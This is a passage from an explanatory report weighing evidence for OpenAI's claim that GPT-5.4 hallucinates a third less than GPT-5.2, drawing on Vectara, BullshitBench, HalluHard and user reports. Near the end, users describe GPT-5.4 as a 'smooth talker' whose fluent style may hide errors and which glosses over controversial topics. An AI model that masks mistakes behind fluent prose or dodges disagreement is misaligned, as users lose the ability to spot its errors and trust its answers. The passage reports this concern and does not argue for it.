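The new set has more than 7,700 articles on law, medicine, finance, technology and other subjects. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes), and about half are complex texts such as technical manuals. Hallucination rates rose sharply on this set. Vectara reported rates above 10% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4, while the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, 3.3%. With this many articles, a rate of 9% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points,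 so the set is easily large enough to show a one-third difference between two models.

The available rates for the GPT-5.4 family don't allow that comparison. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), a secondhand compilation by a site that offers access to many models, lists rates from the May leaderboard of 5.5% for GPT-5.4 mini, 8.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 9.3% for GPT-5.5. It reports that the standard GPT-5.4 was not on the leaderboard then, and it lists no rate for GPT-5.2. Mini and Pro are poor substitutes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, since their own rates differ by almost three points.

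CodingFleet gives a hallucination rate of "~7%" for GPT-5.4 in a table meant to show that reasoning makes models hallucinate more. The table compares this with more than 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, but those are two different models, and according to a footnote, the base GPT-5.4 had no score of its own. In a fairer comparison from Vectara's April 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet hallucinated at a rate of 4.4% without its thinking mode and 4.5% with it.

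Vectara's detector and OpenAI's grader could easily give different verdicts on the same summary. If an article reports that a factory closed in May, and the summary correctly adds that the factory had operated for forty years, OpenAI's grader could confirm the addition on the web and mark it correct. Under Vectara's rules it is a hallucination because the article doesn't mention it. If the article gives the wrong month and the summary repeats it, the summary is faithful to the article, but OpenAI's grader should mark the claim false.

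Errors about private documents are harder to catch with OpenAI's method. If a model misreports a number from a company's internal sales report, a web search won't reveal the mistake, so the grader could catch it only by comparing the answer with the report in the prompt. People who use ChatGPT mainly to summarize their own files therefore have less reason to rely on the 33% figure than people who ask it about public facts.

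### Questions that make no sense

A model can mislead someone without stating anything false if it answers a meaningless question as though it made sense. For example, a manager might ask how far to lower a budget's boiling point before the end of the quarter. The model should point out that budgets have no boiling point rather than give advice on cutting costs.

BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev, tests how models handle questions with nonsensical premises. The first version had 55 questions and the second has 100. According to Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, three models grade every answer independently: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They mark an answer green if the model clearly pushed back, amber if it partially pushed back, and red if it accepted the nonsense. The final score is the average of the three grades, and the graders agree about 80% of the time.

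Gostev publishes the results on GitHub as petergpt, in *BullshitBench v2*, and added the chat version of GPT-5.5 in May 2026:

| GPT-5.5 chat | First version, 55 questions | Second version, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pushback | 15% | 34% |
| Partial pushback | 36% | 39% |
| Accepted the nonsense | 49% | 27% |

The same model accepted nonsense about half the time on one set of questions and about a quarter of the time on the other, so scores from the two sets aren't comparable. GPT-5.5's results also can't show whether GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-5.2.

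BullshitBench is not well suited to comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2 is one of the graders, so it would be marking its own answers as well as GPT-5.4's, and it might give higher scores to answers in its own style. The test also has only 100 questions. If GPT-5.2 accepted nonsense on 30 of them and GPT-5.4 on 20, that would be a reduction of a third, but the difference could still be due to chance.

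A critique also titled *BullshitBench v2* argues that the benchmark confuses noticing nonsense with refusing to engage with it. A model that notices the problem and then tries to work out what the user meant could get a lower grade than one that rejects the question, although many people would find the first answer more helpful. The critique covers 8,000 answers, 100 from each of 80 combinations of model and reasoning level.

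The critique's main statistic is a correlation above 0.95 between a model's score and how often it agrees with any of the top scorers. This is weaker evidence than it looks. If a top scorer gets a green grade on nearly every question, agreeing with it mostly means getting green grades too, which raises the score by definition. The objection about style is still plausible, but better evidence would come from reading the amber answers and counting how many show that the model noticed the problem.

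OpenAI's flagged-prompt test would catch only some of these failures. The grader should mark a claim false if a model stated that budgets boil at a certain temperature, but it would find no error if the model gave ten true sentences about cost control instead. The test would also miss GPT-5.4's main weakness on HealthBench, not asking for missing context, because that omission is not a false claim.

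A question about something that doesn't exist also has a false premise. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and some about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to abstain on invented items and more likely to give a false answer on obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure works leave some trace in the training data, so a guess has a chance of being right.

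GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure facts. But on AA-Omniscience it abstained less at xhigh effort than at medium, so moderate reasoning may encourage abstention more than extensive reasoning does.

### Expert answers with citations

The main HalluHard test is closer to OpenAI's, because it uses conversations and checks individual claims. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The instructions require citations for factual claims.

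Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions each in law, research and medicine. They checked up to five claims in each answer, or at most 1,500 claims per subject for each model. Their grader, based on GPT-5 mini, looks up the cited source and retrieves its full text where necessary. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist, the citation is wrong, or the source doesn't support what the model wrote. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, whereas the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time.

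Programming works differently because answers rarely cite sources. There, a whole answer fails if it contains an invented package, import or function.

Fan and colleagues published their results in February 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, so they could test only its predecessors:

| Hallucination rate | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 46.9% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
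| Research questions | 87.3% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 83.8% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 41.2% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 64.8% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The paper's introduction and the *HalluHard* website give a rate of about 30% for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 with search. The detailed results show 30.2% for Claude but 38.2% for GPT-5.2.

These rates include true statements that the cited source doesn't support, so they don't mean that half of GPT-5.2's statements were false. The questions also deliberately concern specialized subjects. In OpenAI's test on ordinary prompts with browsing, 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims were false.

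The change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 is more informative, because it is an outside check on OpenAI's earlier results. The average hallucination rate on HalluHard fell by 17%, from 64.8% to 53.8%. In OpenAI's December test, false claims fell by 27% between the same two models, and responses with a major error fell by 21%. The tests differ too much for the figures to match exactly, not least because these HalluHard results are without search. But both showed an improvement, which makes it more believable that OpenAI's next reported reduction also reflected real progress.

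The gains on HalluHard also varied by subject. GPT-5.2's rate was 29% lower than GPT-5's on legal cases but 12% lower on medical guidelines. If GPT-5.4's improvement was just as uneven, a doctor or lawyer could learn little about their own field from the single figure of 33%.

#### Search and reasoning effort

Turning on search cut GPT-5.2's average rate by 29%, almost as much as the 33% reduction that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4. The rate fell by about half in programming but rose slightly in law. OpenAI didn't disclose whether it let its models search, and that choice could matter a great deal for some flagged prompts and hardly at all for others.

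Search reduced invented sources much more than inaccurate descriptions of real ones. On research questions, it lowered the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a wrong or nonexistent reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share of claims that the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the links they found. A model could therefore find the right paper without being able to check the details.

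When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4, it wrote that the model improved web research, "particularly for highly specific queries". That improvement should help the model find the right source for questions like HalluHard's, but not necessarily report the source's contents accurately.

Reasoning effort also made a large difference. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Moving from medium to high alone cut the rate by 23%. If OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at a higher setting than GPT-5.2 on the flagged prompts, as it did on GDPval, part of the 33% reduction could come from the setting. But more effort didn't always help. The rate was lower at low effort than at medium, and Fan and colleagues found no consistent benefit from raising the effort once a model was reasoning at all.

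They suggest that longer reasoning leads to longer, more detailed answers, which have more room for mistakes. In the legal test, GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources with no reasoning and 920 at high effort. Similarly, GPT-5.4's gain may have been smaller on whole responses because it made more claims in each one.

#### Mistakes that carry over

On questions that required citations, models hallucinated more in later answers than in the first. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later in the conversation. They attribute this to the conversation history, since each new answer builds on everything before it, including the model's own errors.

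The same thing could have happened in OpenAI's test if the flagged conversations still contained an older model's mistakes. A test that starts each conversation from scratch would exclude these repeated mistakes, and could show a larger or smaller reduction than 33%.

#### How far to trust the grader

To check their grader, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students independently assess more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, and the grader matched their consensus 87.9% of the time. An OpenAI model with web search, which is closer to OpenAI's own method, matched the students' consensus 84.9% of the time.

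Both are better than the 75% agreement OpenAI reported for its GPT-5 grader, but the tasks were different and the sample was small. The gap between the two graders is about four claims. The check also covered only research questions, so it doesn't show how well the grader handles legal or medical sources.

HalluHard catches a kind of error that OpenAI's flagged-prompt test could easily miss. For example, a model might state a rule of evidence correctly but cite a case about something else. A grader that checks only whether the rule is true would accept the claim, but the citation would cause serious problems for a lawyer who copied it into a court filing. An invented case is more likely to count as an error in both tests, if OpenAI's grader treats the citation itself as a claim.

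### Short questions with search

Tests whose questions each have one short answer are much easier to grade, but search has made some of them so easy that they no longer separate strong models. GPT-5 Thinking already scored 95.1% on SimpleQA with web search, as Fan and colleagues point out, and about 3% of the test's reference answers may be wrong.

If a perfect model would lose 3 points to those faulty answers, GPT-5 Thinking's real error rate would be about 1.9%. Cutting that rate by a third would be substantial progress, but it would raise the score only from 95.1% to about 95.7%.

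### What a replication would need

OpenAI did not publish the flagged conversations or grading instructions with its result, so outside researchers cannot replicate the test exactly without them. They could build a similar test by collecting new conversations in which users had flagged errors, ideally from several companies' models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would then answer them with the same search tool and reasoning effort.

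Running HalluHard on GPT-5.4 would be easier, since Fan and colleagues put the project on GitHub. A one-third reduction would lower the rate on legal cases from GPT-5.2's 33.5% to about 22%. With nearly 1,500 claims from each model, chance would be unlikely to produce such a gap unless most of the errors came from a few conversations. The researchers would have to rerun GPT-5.2 at the same time, because search results change, which would make the February figures an unfair baseline.

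## What users reported about GPT-5.4's accuracy

Many people who tried GPT-5.4 in March 2026 found it more reliable than earlier models, especially when it searched the web, while a few thought it had become more careless. Almost all of them reported impressions. Some ran small tests, but none of them counted false claims from both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

The most informative source is Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, which collects dozens of reactions from just after launch. Mowshowitz considered the model a clear improvement on GPT-5.2 and "excellent so far at assembling facts", but warned that users' reports would contradict each other.

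### Search and fact-checking

In Mowshowitz's collection, Nabeel Qureshi described GPT-5.4 as thorough in its searches, precise and "not prone to errors". The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that it did well on medium-sized research projects. Knud Berthelsen thought it kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 in most things and was much better at search.

Rasmus Fonnesbæk also preferred GPT-5.4's search to Claude's, despite disliking most other things about the model. Fonnesbæk inferred "much lower accuracy, reliability and thoughtfulness" from its poor results on BullshitBench, but the inference is weak because the benchmark tests how models handle nonsensical questions, not whether their facts are right. The preference for its search seems to come from using both products.

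Berthelsen and Fonnesbæk compared GPT-5.4 with Claude, and GPT-5.2 might already have searched better than Claude. Their praise still fits GPT-5.4's large gain over GPT-5.2 on BrowseComp. Berthelsen also called GPT-5.4 the first ChatGPT model since o3 that was enjoyable to use.

Clarissa Adjoint gave the most concrete account. While Adjoint was revising notes for a systems programming class in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, GPT-5.4 started comparing the notes and code snippets with the Linux manual pages, which document the system's commands and functions. Adjoint called it a "notably more thorough fact-checker" that was also more aggressive about finding sources for itself. This is better evidence than a general impression because it describes something the model did, but Adjoint didn't report how many mistakes GPT-5.4 found or whether its corrections were right.

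Writesonic, a company that sells marketing software, ran 50 prompts through GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.3 Instant, with both GPT-5.2 models as baselines, and classified every source the models cited. GPT-5.3 Instant tended to cite blog posts about a brand, while GPT-5.4 tended to cite the brand's own website. A company's website is usually the best source for a product's price but a poor one for judging its quality, so the change could make some answers more accurate and others more one-sided. Writesonic did not check whether the answers were correct.

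### Physics, law, mathematics and medicine

Specialists are better placed than most users to spot a wrong answer. Leo Webb, who does physics-related work, asked GPT-5.4 to check for mistakes and fill in steps while studying a graduate textbook, and found it "definitely smarter and clearer thinking than 5.2". This is one of the few reports that compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 on a task where correctness matters, although someone still learning the material will miss some errors.

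Tim Schnabel called GPT-5.4 Pro the best model so far for legal analysis and said its replies were generally shorter than GPT-5.2 Pro's. Shorter replies contain fewer claims that could be wrong, but they can also leave out an exception that matters to the case.

Users' reports about mathematics conflict. A user called Acer thought GPT-5.4 Pro was better than GPT-5.2 Pro at science in general but worse at mathematics because it was "more careless", though more creative in its ideas. Another user, Chaitin's goose, found GPT-5.4 better than GPT-5.2 at getting the right answer but saw no leap in understanding or in the ability to write proofs. Chaitin's goose was not using the Pro version, so the two may have seen different models. Both could also be right about the same model, because a solution can reach the correct final number through a careless step. Such a solution would pass a test that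 checks only the number, but a mathematician reading the proof would find a false statement in it.

The most dramatic medical report comes from Vladimir Mynka, who commented on Blazhev's Product Hunt post. Mynka uploaded an archive of MRI scans and received a summary that felt "surprisingly close" to the radiologist's written conclusion. The radiologist's text gave Mynka an expert reference, but this was a single case with no GPT-5.2 answer for comparison. Two reports on a scan can also read alike and still differ on a finding that determines treatment.

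### Bad answers without a false claim

Several complaints concern answers that OpenAI's grader might have passed. Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur who called GPT-5.4 the best model in the world "by far", asked it to plan a trip. The itinerary looked perfect, but the places it recommended would have been full of students on spring break, and Shumer had to start again with more context. This was a serious omission but not necessarily a factual error, because every statement about those places could have been true.

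In *GPT-5.4 beat human performance on desktop tasks*, published in Nate's Newsletter, the AI commentator Nate B. Jones describes asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. GPT-5.4 Thinking recommended walking and wrote a long, careful explanation, while Claude pointed out in one sentence that the car has to be there. A grader would probably accept the claim that driving 100 meters is more trouble than walking, because it is generally true.

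Jones also had GPT-5.4 combine a messy collection of business files into one database. *GPT-5.4 beat human performance on desktop tasks* (Alex, 2026), a summary of Jones's results, reports that the model processed 461 of the 465 files, far more than Claude. But the database listed 278 customers, including "Mickey Mouse" and "Test Customer", when there should have been about 176. The count was too high by more than half, and no web search could have revealed the mistake.

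Briefly's *I tested GPT-5.4, and the answers were really good* quotes ZDNET's reviewer, who liked the depth of GPT-5.4's analysis but found that the model sometimes answered questions it hadn't been asked. The extra material may be correct and useful, but the added length would be consistent with OpenAI's finding that accuracy improved less for whole responses than for individual claims.

Users disagreed less about whether GPT-5.4 would challenge them. Conrad Barski wrote that it was quick to notice an error in a question and work out what the user had meant. It also pushed back strongly against Mowshowitz, who thought the pushback was sometimes wrong.

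### Which model was answering?

The sharpest criticism of GPT-5.4's factual accuracy came from Jones's tests, but it may apply to a different model. Jones ran six blind tests comparing GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the models' names hidden from the judge. *GPT-5.4 Let Mickey Mouse Into a Production Database. Nobody Noticed* (Jones, 2026) reported that GPT-5.4 in Thinking mode competed for first place on factual questions. It correctly gave the mass of the Higgs boson, a closing price for Apple's shares and the exponent for matrix multiplication, a measure of how fast computers can multiply large tables of numbers.

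ChatGPT's answers to the same questions ranked last when it was set to Auto. One answer listed the 2024 Nobel laureates when the question was about 2025. Alex says accuracy dropped by 2.0 to 2.5 points on a five-point scale, and that one answer got a company's revenue wrong by a factor of three.

Jones treated Thinking and Auto as two modes of GPT-5.4. But Auto lets ChatGPT choose between a fast answer and longer reasoning, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT just got another brain boost with GPT-5.4 Thinking* reported that GPT-5.3 Instant remained the default model in the standard chat. The wrong laureates may well have come from GPT-5.3 Instant, so the gap between Thinking and Auto isn't evidence that GPT-5.4 itself was unreliable. Jones's advice to switch to Thinking for factual questions is sound either way, for those whose subscription included it.

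The same confusion could affect any complaint from March that doesn't name the mode. Someone who read about the new model, asked ChatGPT a question and got a wrong answer could easily have blamed GPT-5.4 for another model's mistake.

### Attempts to compare GPT-5.4 with older models

The developer Mejba Ahmed came closest to testing OpenAI's claim directly. *I Tested GPT 5.4 Thinking* (Ahmed, 2026) describes "several factual recall tests" on technical specifications, historical dates and programming documentation. GPT-5.4 was more careful with uncertain answers and wrote, for example, that it was not confident about a version number. Ahmed believed that GPT-5.2 "would have confidently hallucinated" a plausible answer in such cases.

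That wording doesn't make clear whether Ahmed asked GPT-5.2 the same questions or relied on memory. Ahmed did compare the two models' token use on ten tasks, and reported that GPT-5.4 used 22% fewer tokens. Ahmed gave no such count for factual errors, and the hallucination row in Ahmed's comparison table contains OpenAI's 33%. Ahmed's observation also seems to conflict with the results on AA-Omniscience, where GPT-5.4 abstained or gave a partially correct answer about half as often as GPT-5.2. Ahmed may have used search or lower reasoning effort, or happened to ask about things on which GPT-5.4 was cautious.

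A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, includes a claim that GPT-5.4 "looks worse than 5.1" and a small blind test. Three models summarized the same lecture, then each judged all three summaries without knowing which model wrote which. They agreed on the best one. Hiding the names was sensible, but the models were judging their own summaries along with the others, the test used only one lecture, and a preference for one summary doesn't show that it had the fewest errors.

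Professional reviewers mostly tested abilities other than accuracy. Amanda Caswell gave the model seven prompts for the Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT-5.4 is OpenAI’s fastest model yet*. They included requests for a newsletter launch plan, a choice between three holiday destinations and a prediction about smartphones. Caswell concluded that the model was much better at thinking through problems, but doesn't report checking the travel costs or any other facts in the answers.

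| Trial | Compared with | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed, several factual questions | GPT-5.2, possibly from memory | Impression of caution, no counts |
| Jones, six blind tests | Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judged quality, including factual accuracy |
| Writesonic, 50 prompts | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant | Kinds of sources cited |
| Tom's Guide, seven prompts | Earlier models, from experience | Overall impression |

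Some apparent confirmation from users relies on OpenAI's own figures. On the forum Hacker News, diddddy suggested in *GPT-5.4 is interesting for one boring reason* that the model needed fewer retries, and asked whether others had noticed this. The post gave no numbers, and none of the replies answered the question. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4's Real Improvement* then presented the post as a developer's case for the model and wrote that "the numbers back this up", citing OpenAI's 33% and 18% figures. The post and the figures don't confirm each other, though a reader could think they do, because the developer had measured nothing and OpenAI's figures were themselves the claim that needed support.

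### Why users could disagree even if OpenAI was right

The 18% reduction in faulty responses that OpenAI reported is hard to notice in ordinary use. Suppose that 40% of GPT-5.2's answers to difficult questions contain an error, and that GPT-5.4 reduces this by 18%, to 32.8%. A user asks each model 20 such questions and catches every mistake. If errors occur independently, there is roughly a 62% chance that GPT-5.4 will make fewer errors, a 12% chance of a tie and a 26% chance that it will make more, leading the user to conclude wrongly that it is less accurate. A user would need to ask each model about 700 questions to have an 80% chance of reliably detecting the difference.

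A user called Yua reported a "drop on accuracy" on everything except social conversation, but gave no example. Without one, readers can't tell whether Yua saw a real weakness in a particular kind of work or had a run of bad luck.

Impressions also depend on when people form them. In *Random performance drop / hallucinations during certain periods of time*, a GPT-5.2 user described periods of very frequent hallucinations and others when the model was almost flawless, though OpenAI's status page showed no problems. If that person had switched to GPT-5.4 during a bad period, the new model would have seemed like a great improvement even if it was no better on average.

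Many users had a low opinion of GPT-5.2. In *5.2 regressed behavior, bad memory, hallucinates*, one user complained that it lost track of the conversation and sometimes answered the wrong question. A commenter in Mowshowitz's collection said GPT-5.4 felt like an improvement "probably because 5.2 was so unhelpful". Users who are relieved that a new model is more pleasant to use can easily come to believe it is more accurate too.

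Users who switched to GPT-5.4 also got better web research and a new writing style, and some ran it at high reasoning settings. Berthelsen kept Extended Thinking on permanently, and Shumer praised the standard version with heavy thinking. Their praise therefore reflects all of these factors, not just the model's knowledge.

GPT-5.4's new style may have hidden some errors, since mistakes are harder to notice in fluent writing and vague answers are harder to prove wrong. The user armistice liked GPT-5.4 but thought it was "a bit of a smooth talker", like o3, and had concerns about its honesty. Another user, Helen, noticed that it glossed over controversial topics where GPT-5.2 would have argued.

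In *GPT-5.5 Behavior Feedback* (2026), a forum user noticed fewer hallucinations in GPT-5.5 than in earlier versions such as GPT-5.4 and found its answers more concise. The first observation matches OpenAI's results, but the second is harder to reconcile with them because OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 made more claims per response than GPT-5.4 on flagged prompts.

Mowshowitz's readers are not a random sample either. They follow AI closely and often pay for several models, and Mowshowitz presumed that followers who answered the accompanying polls were biased towards Anthropic. That bias would make praise for an OpenAI model more notable, but people who post about a model in its first days also tend to be enthusiasts. Counting favorable and unfavorable comments would therefore be a poor way to estimate how often GPT-5.4 was wrong.

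The praise for search and source-checking is the best supported, because it came from people who disagreed about the rest of the model and because Adjoint described a specific behavior that would catch errors. The complaints about missed context are also credible, since Shumer made one while praising GPT-5.4 above every other model. The reports on closed-book facts and mathematics are too few and too inconsistent to show whether GPT-5.4 was better than GPT-5.2 at either.
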